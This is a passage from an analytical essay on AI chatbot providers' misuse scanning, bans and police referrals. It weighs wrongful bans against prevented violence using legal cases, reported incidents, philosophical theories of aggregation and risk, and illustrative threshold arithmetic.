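American users have far fewer rights against a provider. The constitutional guarantee of due process binds the government, not private companies. No general federal law requires a provider to give reasons for a ban, hear an appeal or publish its error rate. A banned user can sue for breach of contract, but the company wrote the terms. Lawmakers in Florida, Texas and Congress have proposed rights to notice and appeal, mainly for social media users.

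Proposals for regulating AI misuse have focused on access to data. De Mello Barreto suggests that a law requiring providers to monitor for catastrophic misuse could let users sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. This right to sue would not help a user whose data the company handled properly but misunderstood.

Congress might not be able to fill the gap by setting a maximum error rate. Douek told Hendrix that ordering social media companies to keep their errors within a certain range would be unconstitutional, because it would interfere with decisions about speech. That argument less clearly protects an AI provider that closes an account over a private conversation.

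### Judging the system as a whole

In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its software then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, while scammers' advertisements still got through. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) uses the case to argue that a platform that large cannot enforce any rule without making both kinds of mistake. The useful questions are therefore what error rates are reasonable and which kind of error to prefer.

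An appeal does not raise those questions. It can settle whether a volunteer's advertisement was harmless, but not whether Facebook should have made its software so strict. Platforms also change how strict their software is. Douek describes how Facebook enforced its rules more aggressively at times of possible unrest, accepting that it would remove more posts that were harmless. If a chatbot provider did the same after a terrorist attack, the novelist might lose her account over a chapter that would have passed a week earlier. Her appeal would be about the chapter, even though she lost her account because of the stricter setting.

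In a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022), she calls the usual remedy of giving users ever more rights to individual review "accountability theatre". She argues that lawmakers treat each decision like a small court case and pay too little attention to the design choices companies make before any case arises. She knows of no evidence that more procedure for each user makes decisions more accurate, and notes that human reviewers also make many mistakes.

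American law already judges some procedures this way when the government is the one deciding. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a review of his file. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, and set out three things to weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the current procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
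- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The court held that the risk of error should be judged across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". So a procedure can be fair even though it fails some people, if a better one would cost too much relative to the errors it would prevent.

Suppose a provider is about to ban 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them innocent, and could first ask each account holder for an explanation. If handling each account costs $5 and the replies save 3,000 innocent users, the provider pays about $167 for each wrongful ban it avoids. That seems worth spending to protect a novelist who would lose her drafts, but not someone with an unused free account. The 95,000 real offenders would also keep their access while the provider waited for replies. These numbers are invented, but a provider could calculate its own.

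The parties gave the court reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that people had pursued to a late stage of appeal. The court considered such figures relevant but not decisive. Anthropic's reversal rate also depends on what it is measured against, since the bans it lifted amounted to 10.6% of appeals but only 0.37% of all bans.

Part of the court's reasoning favours the novelist. The court thought a written procedure was adequate for Eldridge because disability decisions depend largely on medical evidence, which doctors can document, whereas welfare decisions may depend on whether someone is telling the truth. Deciding whether the novelist is really writing a novel is much more like deciding a welfare case, so letting her explain herself would probably prevent more errors than it would have in disability cases.

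### The person wrongly accused

Justice William Brennan's dissent in *Mathews* described how the Eldridge family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and how the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. Good average results across all disability cases would not have resolved their complaint.

The novelist could say the same. If the provider tells her that 98% of its bans are correct, that explains why a stranger might doubt her, but it doesn't address the manuscript she sent. She wants someone to consider whether she did what the provider accuses her of. A provider that refused to do this because it seldom changed the result would be using her to keep its costs down.

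The only way to guarantee that nobody is ever wrongly accused is to accuse no one, so this view needs a more workable standard. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered one in his essay *Principle, Policy, Procedure*. He argued that people have no right to the most accurate procedure possible, but do have a right to one that gives proper weight to the injustice of a mistaken punishment, as distinct from the inconvenience. By that standard, a provider that counted a wrongful ban only as lost subscription income would wrong the novelist even if its error rate were low.

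Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, defends individual procedures on different grounds. She replies to Douek that scholars had long described content moderation as a system, and that appeals and individual decisions are parts of any such system. She also worries that presenting the systemic and individual approaches as alternatives could undo protections that advocates fought hard to win. This seems right as a warning to lawmakers, but it doesn't answer Douek's doubt about whether the protections make decisions more accurate. Neither of them can settle that factual question without the companies' data.

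### Can a probability alone justify a sanction?

A puzzle from the philosophy of law helps to separate the two complaints. In L. Jonathan Cohen's example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid, so the chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, yet most people think it would be wrong to make a spectator pay on this evidence. Many would still think so if the chance were 99%.

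Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to explain why in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a cab causes an accident, and the only evidence of which company it belonged to is that Red Cab runs six in ten of the cabs in town. She argued that liability requires evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. A witness who saw a red cab provides this, because the cab's colour caused the witness's belief. Red Cab's market share would be the same whoever caused the accident.

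David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They ask whether the evidence would have led to the same belief if the accusation had been false. (They call evidence that passes "sensitive", a meaning unrelated to a scanner's sensitivity.) The rodeo figures fail because they would be just as strong evidence against an honest spectator. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher doubt that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. Their practical reason for caring about it is that people have little incentive to obey the law if their chance of punishment depends on what everyone else does.

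A flag on a threatening message does fairly well on both tests. Someone planning an attack writes the message because of the plan, and without the plan the scanner would probably have had nothing to flag. The evidence is of the right kind but can still be far too weak, as with the hypothetical violence scanner, where 99% of the flagged users were innocent.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose fraudsters own 98% of new accounts from one block of internet addresses, and a provider bans the whole block. The evidence is strong, but a genuine customer there loses her account because of her neighbours, and she could not have prevented this by acting differently. She would have the same complaint however high the percentage was, whereas a user flagged by the violence scanner objects largely to the percentage.

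One objection is that insisting on individual evidence can produce more mistakes. A witness who is right 80% of the time is less reliable than a 98% statistic, and waiting for each fraudster to act would allow more damage. The incentive argument is also weaker here, because the provider mainly wants to stop the fraud, however its decisions affect fraudsters' incentives. This is a good reason to let a probability trigger a temporary limit or a request for more information, but not to record that a particular customer committed fraud, because that is a claim about her and not about the block.

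### Whether the two views compete

A provider with enough staff to hear appeals can easily measure its errors as well, so the individual and systemic views need not compete much for staff time. At ten minutes each, reading the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take about 66,000 hours. Rechecking a random sample of 10,000 bans at the same rate would take about 1,700 hours, or 2.5% of that. If the checkers judged correctly, this would estimate the share of bans that were wrong to within about one percentage point.

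Applying each view also requires information from the other. OQ won because a court knew how the bank generally treated scores, so enforcing one person's right can require figures about many people. An error rate, in turn, is only as accurate as the judgements used to calculate it, and in a case like the novelist's, the best evidence may be the manuscript she sends with her appeal.

Someone who cares only about individual rights should still want the count. The four answers at best give the provider a reply to users who complain. A wrongly banned user who never appeals has the same right not to be falsely accused as the novelist, and nobody will learn of the violation unless the provider looks for it.

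A conflict remains when hearing users is expensive and rarely changes the result. Douek's approach would then favour spending the money on a better scanner, which might spare more innocent users than the hearings did. That seems right for blocked answers and short delays, because the harm is small and users can usually try again. But when a ban labels someone a likely attacker or child abuser, the provider should hear the user even if this changes few outcomes, because it is making a serious accusation that the user may be able to disprove.

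## Can preventing rare serious harm justify the burden on innocent users?

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations had reportedly concerned gun violence, and decided not to tell the police. Eight months later, that user carried out one of Canada's worst mass shootings, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police allege that she killed eight people, wounded about 25 more and then killed herself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Anyone who objects to wrongful bans and mistaken police visits has to explain how those harms compare with deaths like these.

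### What Tumbler Ridge shows about thresholds

OpenAI's automated scanner had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so the company closed the account and did nothing more.

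After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. OpenAI discovered the account after the police released her name. Seven families of victims have sued the company. According to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026), they claim that no such safeguard existed and that she followed OpenAI's instructions for opening a new account after a ban. They also claim that OpenAI kept quiet to protect its reputation before selling shares to the public. These are allegations, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

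OpenAI's criteria are now more flexible and no longer require a user to mention a target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would report the account if it found it today. She dated the work on them to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen its test before the killings. She also promised that OpenAI would regularly reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence. Lowering those thresholds would affect far more people than changing the referral criteria, because they determine whose chats a reviewer reads.

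The case shows that a company can detect a dangerous user, review her conversations and still fail to prevent her attack because its threshold for calling the police is too high. A lower threshold might have helped, unlike a more accurate scanner, but nobody knows what the police would have done with a report eight months before the shooting.

The Tumbler Ridge case does not show how low the threshold for reporting users to the police should be. Suppose OpenAI banned 20 other people that year whose chats looked much like the killer's. Reporting all of them would have been an easy decision. If it banned 20,000 such people, the same policy would have reported 20,000 users to the police to reach one killer. The case would look the same either way, and OpenAI has not published the number. Its statement that it would refer the account today is also weak evidence about its new criteria, because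 everyone at the company now knows about the killings. A fairer test would be to mix her chats with similar ones and give them to reviewers who did not recognise them.

Pressure on a provider also comes mostly from missed attacks. These lead to lawsuits and meetings with government ministers, whereas a mistaken referral leaves one upset person, who may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to public failures will therefore tend to keep lowering it. It would face much the same pressure even if the old threshold had been right, though it may not have been.

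### Referrals that led to arrest

A case in Florida comes close to what OpenAI hopes a referral will achieve. In May 2026, the company made an emergency disclosure about a 25-year-old man in Palm Beach County, and the FBI passed it to the sheriff's office. According to court records described in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), the man had spent about two months writing an increasingly detailed plan to kill his former girlfriend and himself. The plan included weapons he claimed to have bought and details of her schedule. Detectives compared the chats with anonymous harassing messages she had kept, and said both contained details unique to him.

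On 13 August, he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal conviction and sentenced him to eight years of probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor. He may not own weapons or contact her.

A guilty plea can be weak evidence, since a defendant may accept a lenient deal out of fear of a long sentence. The Florida man faced up to 25 years, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of *USA Today* reporting, and the deal spared him prison. But his former girlfriend had her own record of the harassment, which did not depend on OpenAI's judgement. The referral was correct about the stalking. It is unknown whether he would have killed her, as is nearly always the case when police intervene before an attack.

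The other Florida case is harder to classify. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that deputies had arrested a woman at home after Anthropic passed on a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article based on press accounts of the arrest report, adds that she first wrote this shortly after five on a Saturday morning. The following night she wrote that she had got a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human team read them before the company called the police. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

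Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she now faces a second-degree felony charge. Even a conviction might not establish whether she was dangerous, because the charge concerns what she wrote, not what she would have done. The flag was correct if Anthropic's system was meant to detect threats, but nobody can yet say whether it was correct if the system was meant to detect people about to attack someone.

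Brinsa also describes a San Francisco man who told Claude one Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company reported him to the police the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged. Anthropic had good reason to worry, but it was poorly placed to be impartial because the threat was against its own staff.

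In Brazil, a mistake would have done far more harm. On 19 June 2026, police in the state of Espírito Santo arrested a farmer who has an eight-year-old son. Diário do Nordeste's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they acted on an FBI alert and accused him of planning to kill the boy to avoid paying child support. Investigators also allege that he researched poisons and considered hiring a gunman, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito* (2026).

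The farmer spent 54 days in custody. According to a report citing the BBC, which Rijo recounts, he was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The officer who read the chats in the Florida stalking case also had only the man's messages.

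Leaving out the AI's replies protects some privacy, and Cheon and colleagues want companies to pass on no more than necessary. But the replies can contain evidence of innocence. If the police received only the novelist's messages, they would read the bomber's monologue without ChatGPT's remarks about its pacing, which suggest that it is fiction.

OpenAI cited the farmer's case as one of two pieces of evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The referral may well have prevented a murder, but the accusation is untested, so it isn't proof. The known cases are also a biased sample, because reporters hear about arrests, while a police visit to a user who turns out to be a novelist produces no court record.

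### How likely must the danger be?

The company was not certain in any of these cases when it had to decide. A provider that waited for certainty would rarely act, so it needs a way to judge how much doubt to accept.

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user will really do serious harm unless somebody intervenes. *L* is the size of that harm, *e* is the chance that the sanction prevents it, and *C* is the harm that the sanction does to an innocent person. If the provider acts, it prevents an expected harm of *p* × *e* × *L*. It also wrongs an innocent person with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting does more good than harm when:

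```
peL > (1 − p)C
```

Collecting the terms in *p* on the left gives *p*(*C* + *eL*) > *C*, so the provider should act when:

```
p > C / (C + eL)
```

Suppose that a death is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban. If a ban always prevented the death, the threshold for banning a user would be 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it worked one time in ten, the threshold would be 1/101, or about 1%. Among users flagged by the hypothetical violence scanner, 0.9% were dangerous. Banning them on the flag alone would be justified if bans always worked, but would fall just short if they worked one time in ten. People who argue about whether 0.9% is enough may disagree about how often bans work (*e*), which hardly anyone has measured.

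At Tumbler Ridge, the ban apparently prevented nothing. If *e* is zero, the threshold is *C*/*C*, or 100%, and no amount of evidence justifies a ban as a way to prevent an attack. The provider could still have a good reason to ban the user, such as not wanting its model to help with an attack.

A police referral does more harm to an innocent person than a ban, but it is also more likely to stop an attacker. In the next table, a death still counts as 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful ban. All the table's figures are invented.

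| Action | Harm to an innocent person (*C*) | Chance of preventing the death (*e*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Ban that the user can easily evade | 1 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Referral, usually a police visit | 50 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Referral, usually weeks in custody | 500 | 0.5 | 50% |

The threshold depends on the ratio of *C* to *e*. In the table, a referral is five times as effective as an ordinary ban but 50 times as harmful to the innocent, so it needs much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, 45% of the users still under suspicion after human review were dangerous if the reviewers were good, and 7.5% if they were poor. A 45% chance that a user is dangerous could justify a police visit but not weeks in custody, while a 7.5% chance could justify neither.

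A provider can't fully control which of these it causes. It sends the same kind of report to police who will make a polite visit and to police who will jail a man for 54 days, so *C* depends on where the user lives and how the police there behave. A company that applies one threshold worldwide treats these risks as equal.

The formula leaves out the moral distinction many people draw between doing harm and failing to prevent it. A provider that wrongly bans the novelist harms her itself, whereas a bombing is primarily the bomber's act. People who think doing harm is worse will want to give *C* more weight. Giving it ten times the weight raises the threshold about as much as making the sanction ten times less effective. The case for this extra weight is somewhat weaker if the provider's own model helped to plan the attack.

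The result also depends heavily on how much worse a death is than a ban. American agencies typically value preventing one death at over $10 million in their cost-benefit analyses. By that measure, if a death is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban, the ban does over $10,000 of damage. That is plausible for a developer who loses a client's project, but not for someone who rarely opens her free account. If her loss is worth $5, a death is at least two million times as bad. With *e* at 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.0005% or lower.

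In the hypothetical example, 0.001% of all users were planning violence. That is above the threshold, so under the formula the provider should ban everyone with such an account, flagged or not. The reasoning is flawed, possibly because it assumes that a provider may add up small losses to many people and compare the total with a death.

### Can many small losses outweigh a death?

If bans prevent one attack in ten, the violence scanner causes about 1,100 wrongful bans for each attack it stops. The formula compares the total harm of those bans with the loss of one life. If each ban is a thousandth as bad as a death, together they are slightly worse than one death.

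The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of sum. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and that people may object only on their own behalf. In his best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers.

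Here this view works against the novelist, even though it protects individuals from being outweighed by the combined interests of many others. The person who would die in the attack has the most to lose, and each wrongly banned user resembles a viewer who misses the match. On this reasoning, neither 1,100 wrongful bans nor 1.1 million would outweigh a death. A mistaken police visit is more serious than a ban, but still much less serious than a death.

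Scanlon does give innocent users grounds to demand care. He thinks the chance of a harm shows how much care people must take to avoid it, but doesn't make the harm less important. A provider could not defend a wrongful referral by saying that such mistakes are rare if it could have prevented this one by reading another page of the chat.

Alex Voorhoeve argues in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) that smaller claims can add up against a larger one, but only if they are serious enough to be *relevant* to it. To test relevance, he asks what a person could permissibly do for her own sake. She must put up with a headache if that would save a stranger's life, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But she may be allowed to save her own limb instead of the stranger, so enough lost limbs might outweigh a death.

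It would be wrong for the novelist to let a stranger die to keep a free chatbot account, so on Voorhoeve's view even a million such losses are irrelevant when weighed against a life. It would probably also be wrong for her to do so to avoid an awkward fifteen minutes with a police officer. But an innocent father might be permitted to put himself first if the alternative were 54 days in jail and a ban on seeing his child. If so, wrongful detentions would be added together and weighed against the lives that referrals save, and enough of them would outweigh those lives.

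Voorhoeve's test seems to fit what most people think about the two sanctions better than either adding up all the harms or refusing to add them, as Scanlon does. It also gives a provider a reason to record how its mistakes harm each person. A million wrongful bans may include a few thousand that destroyed someone's livelihood, and under the test those could add up even if the others didn't count at all. The weakness is that the test draws a sharp line between relevant and irrelevant harms, although harms vary by degree. A developer's loss of three weeks' income may not count at all, while a loss of three months' income counts in full.

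### Judging the risk before or after the mistake

These comparisons set the person who dies against the people who lose their accounts, but when a provider designs its scanner, it doesn't know who will be in either group. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that a policy should be judged by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, a view called *ex ante* contractualism. His main example is a choice between two vaccines for a million children who will otherwise die. One would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would leave almost all of them unharmed but fail one in a thousand, so about a thousand would die. Frick thinks the riskier vaccine is permissible because it gives every child better prospects.

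The same reasoning applies to the violence scanner. If the scanner stops 900 of the attacks planned by its billion users, each with one victim who is also a user, it gives the average user about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of having her life saved. It also gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful ban. The scanner is worth the risk to her only if a death is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a ban, which is the same ratio that adding up the harms produced. When a policy spreads its risks and benefits evenly, Frick's approach gives the same answer as adding up the harms, without requiring anyone to accept a loss for strangers.

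But scanners put some users at more risk than others. The novelist in an earlier example had about an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged because of her subject. If each flag led to a ban, and a death were 1,000 times as bad as a ban, her expected loss would be about 200 times her expected gain. She could object to the policy on her own behalf, before anything had happened to her, even if most people could expect to gain from it.

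Some people also gain much more from scanning than average. The woman in Florida was being stalked by a man who was describing her murder to a chatbot. If scanning lowered her chance of being killed by only a tenth of a percentage point, that would be worth as much to her as avoiding a wrongful ban that was otherwise certain. That benefit is over five times the novelist's expected loss. So this view supports scanning most strongly when a threat targets a particular person, and least when the possible victims are spread across a whole country, as they were before Tumbler Ridge.

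Many philosophers find that result hard to accept. If a provider knows that eight people will die unless it acts, it seems strange that their claims should be weaker because nobody knows which town they live in. Critics of Frick therefore prefer to judge a policy *ex post*, by how things turn out for those it affects. This approach gives full weight to the eight dead and to every innocent person the police visited, but it leaves open whether to add the visits together, which is where Scanlon and Voorhoeve disagree.

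Even if every police referral OpenAI made were mistaken, the average user would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being reported in a given year. But Frick does not think that good prospects beforehand justify everything a policy later does to people. Choosing a few citizens at random for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, but it would still be wrong to force those chosen to take part. He suggests breaking such a policy into stages and asking whether each stage can be justified to each person at the time.

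For misuse flagging, this means that scanning everyone and penalizing a flagged user need separate justifications. A 1 in 1,000 risk may be acceptable while everyone faces it. Once the scanner has flagged the novelist, the provider is deciding what to do to her in particular, and it can no longer justify its decision by how low her risk was beforehand. The comparison with medical experiments is imperfect, because the experimenters know they are harming an innocent person, while the provider doesn't know whether she is innocent. But it can often find out more before it acts, by reading further or asking her, and if it chooses not to, it has to justify that choice to her as well. There is usually time to check before a ban, but there may not be when a user threatens to attack someone tonight, and the possible victims then have the stronger claim.

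### Is it fairer to screen everyone?

A provider could reduce the total number of wrong flags by scanning fewer people, for example only those who discuss weapons or live in certain countries. Katerina Hadjimatheou gives reasons to hesitate in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance* (2014). She argues that in many cases targeted screening treats people more like suspects than mass screening does, although critics often make this complaint about mass screening. When airport guards take aside only some passengers, everyone can see whom they distrust, whereas scanning every passenger singles nobody out.

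She also argues that screening everyone often deters wrongdoing better than screening selected users. Someone who knows that a provider watches only certain kinds of user can try not to look like one of them.

This is a good argument against scanning by nationality or religion, but it is less persuasive about what happens after the scan. Airport passengers all walk through the same machine, and a false alarm is usually resolved within minutes, while they are still there to explain. A chatbot user may never learn about the alarm. Mistakes also fall unevenly even when everyone is scanned the same way, because a scholar of terrorism will be flagged far more often than someone who asks for recipes. After ten reviews, she could fairly feel singled out, even though the provider did not choose her in advance.

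Hadjimatheou thinks that untargeted screening is easiest to justify when it enforces the rules of a particular activity or institution, and that targeted methods are usually better for enforcing the criminal law. Scanning every chat to ban scammers from a service resembles airport screening, while scanning every chat for crimes to report is closer to police searching every house in a city. The same software can do both, so the fairness of screening everyone depends partly on who receives the results.

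### Users who were never flagged

A billion people who are never flagged may still change what they write because they know software is checking it. Researchers call this a *chilling effect*. It can be desirable, as when a fraudster doesn't ask for help with a fake invoice, but it does damage when people avoid asking things they are entitled to ask.

The best-known evidence comes from the period around Snowden's revelations about American spying in June 2013. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as Al Qaeda and car bombs. Views fell immediately after the revelations, and the longer trend changed from rising to falling. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, using Google's data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. People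 had separately rated the terms for sensitivity, and searches fell for those that raters thought could get someone into trouble with the American government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally embarrassing terms.

Observing behaviour is better than asking people how they would react, but neither study could establish why any individual stopped reading or searching. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Both studies concern government surveillance, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a company checks for breaches of its terms.

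Penney's follow-up, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), used hypothetical scenarios to compare how American internet users respond to different threats. Respondents said government surveillance and legal notices addressed to them personally would discourage them most, more than surveillance by companies. This suggests that scanning alone chills people less than scanning that can lead to police involvement, and that a warning sent to one user may affect her more than a clause in the terms of service. But answers to hypothetical questions are only a rough guide to what people do.

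Research on chatbot users is newer and smaller. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who had sought sexual and reproductive health information, nine participants worried about government access to conversations on subjects such as abortion. They feared that a keyword or their location could get them flagged. Others thought the subject was not especially risky, trusted the company, or lived in states with less restrictive laws. The concern about abortion is specific to the United States, but it shows why the current purpose of a scan may not reassure users, who also have to trust what the authorities will want to find in the future.

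*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that a few participants typed to chatbots instead of speaking because they were afraid of getting absorbed and revealing too much. Yet almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, including details of grief and trauma. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of nearly 2,000 American adults, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in such findings, but they are consistent with the study.

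People still confide in chatbots, perhaps because scanning discourages them very little or because few of them know about it. No study has yet measured what users stopped asking after a widely reported referral. A provider could start with the arrest of the Florida woman who described Claude as her diary, and compare how many people discussed violent thoughts before and after the news.

Even a small effect could matter, because it would fall on so many people. The scanner's benefit to the average user is *bseL*, where *b* is the base rate and *s* the sensitivity. Its cost is the expected harm of a wrongful ban, (1 − *b*)*fC*, where *f* is the false-positive rate, plus whatever she loses by being watched, *k*. Scanning does more good than harm when:

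```
bseL > (1 − b)fC + k
```

If we use the violence scanner's figures and assume that a death is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban and that bans always work, the left side is 0.009*C*. Wrongful bans do 0.001*C* of harm. The net benefit therefore disappears if being watched harms the average user by more than 0.008*C*, which is about $80 if a wrongful ban does $10,000 of harm. Some users would lose nothing by being watched, but the novelist might lose more than $80 by dropping a chapter.

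Scanlon would deny that a billion small losses of this kind could outweigh a life. But some chilling effects are not small. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may decide, after reading about an arrest, not to mention them to a chatbot that could have persuaded him to get help. A user who intends an attack may move to a model that runs on his own computer, where no provider can see what he writes. Either decision could lead to a death, and neither would appear in a provider's count of the attacks it prevented.

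## Which safeguards would reduce or justify the burden?

Most safeguards against wrongful bans either prevent some errors or make each one less harmful. A few only reveal how many errors there are, but a provider needs that number to justify the rest. As in the earlier formulas, the table uses *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate, *C* for the harm a sanction does to an innocent user, and *k* for the harm that monitoring does to the average user.

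| Safeguard | What it changes in the arithmetic | What it changes in the flow of information |
|---|---|---|
| Graded sanctions | Lowers *C* | The condition for using a flag against the user |
| Second review | Lowers *f* for the final decision, and *s* a little | Adds a recipient |
| Separate thresholds | Sets *f* and *s* for each kind of misuse | The condition for passing a flag to a reviewer |
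| Reasons, prompt appeals, return of data | Lowers *C* | Makes the user a recipient |
| Random audits | Nothing directly, but measures the share of bans that are wrong | Adds outside recipients |
| Error budget | Limits the total number of wrongful bans | Sets a condition on the whole practice |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Lowers *f* for approved users | Adds identity documents and the company that checks them |
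| Reports on patterns only | Lowers *k* | The information type, from one person's chat to a summary of many |
| Confidential processing | Cuts *f* and *s* to zero for action against accounts | Removes every recipient after the model |

### Milder sanctions for weaker evidence

Under graded sanctions, a flag from the scanner alone might only make the chatbot answer more cautiously. If a reviewer agreed with the flag, the company might warn the user, and it would ban the user only on strong evidence. The hypothetical violence scanner would still flag about a million innocent users. But if a period of cautious answers does a hundredth of the harm of a ban, those million mistakes would do only as much harm as 10,000 wrongful bans.

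Providers already vary their sanctions, though mainly by the severity of the offence. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists severity and repeat violations among the factors the company considers, but not how sure it is that a violation occurred. Planning a massacre is among the most severe offences, but because it is so rare, flags for it are also among the least likely to be correct. Grading by severity alone can therefore impose the harshest sanctions on the users most likely to have been wrongly flagged.

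A company can disable an account until the user passes an age check, or give the user time to complete the check first. When Anthropic detects signs that a user may be under 18, it disables the account and restores it only after the user proves their age through Yoti, an outside verification company. OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to finish an age check before it disables the account. An adult who finishes in time keeps access, but a child may also keep using the service for two months.

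A provider could also require several flags before it bans anyone. The novelist in the earlier example had 200 conversations about her fictional bombing, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a wrong flag. Her chance of at least one wrong flag was 18%, but her chance of three or more is only about 0.1%. That figure assumes the errors are independent. If she keeps pasting in revised versions of the same chapter, three flags may be one mistake repeated. The rule would also let more attackers avoid a ban. A scanner that flags 30% of revealing conversations would flag 83% of attackers who have five such conversations at least once, but only 16% three or more times, so the rule suits spam much better than planned violence.

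### A second reviewer

Suppose the weaker of the two review teams described earlier, which upholds 90% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones, checks the violence scanner's flags. About 8,100 dangerous users and 100,000 innocent ones remain under suspicion. A second review with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first's, would reduce these numbers to 7,290 and 10,000. The PPV would rise from 7.5% to 42%, but the provider would clear 810 more dangerous users. The second review would cover about 108,000 cases, roughly a year's work for nine people at ten minutes a case.

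Two people who read the same chapter under the same guidelines will probably share some mistakes. If the second reviewer upheld half of the wrong flags, 50,000 innocent users would still be flagged and the PPV would be only 13%. To be useful, a second reviewer should not know the first one's verdict and should have evidence the first one lacked, such as the user's answer to a question.

OpenAI investigates its most serious cases a second time, but it has not disclosed whether the investigators see the first reviewer's conclusion. For ordinary cases, its moderation page says only that staff "may review" flagged content.

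### A separate threshold for each kind of misuse

A provider that wants at least a share *t* of its flags to be correct can rearrange the PPV formula to find the highest false-positive rate it can accept:

```
f = sb(1 − t) / (t(1 − b))
```

With *t* at 50% and a sensitivity of 90%, the limit is 0.0009% for planned violence, as calculated earlier, and 4.7% for fraud among new accounts, where 1 in 20 is fraudulent. The same standard of evidence therefore allows an error rate over 5,000 times as high for fraud. At 4.7%, the provider would flag 45,000 of the 950,000 genuine new customers in the earlier example, so it also needs a limit on *f*. A scanner that meets the strict limit for violence will miss more attackers.

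Errors also have different causes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain the same personal details as attempts to track someone. The classifiers also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A provider that knows which rule caused an error can adjust that rule alone, instead of loosening every threshold and letting through more misuse of all kinds.

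Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards have different rules for different kinds of misuse. The company blocks ransomware development and mass data theft by default, and users can't apply for an exception. It also blocks work that defenders may need, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but defenders can apply for an exception. These rules cover only blocked requests, so they don't show whether the threshold for bans also varies by kind of misuse.

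### What a banned user gets

A reason helps a wrongly banned user only if it is specific enough to answer. The novelist would learn little from the word "violence". If the provider named the conversation in which a character boards a train with a bomb, she could send the manuscript the same day. The provider could still withhold the exact words that set off the scanner, so that real offenders learn less about evading it. OpenAI says on its moderation page that it "may" give details and reasons. European law already requires services that store what users provide to give reasons.

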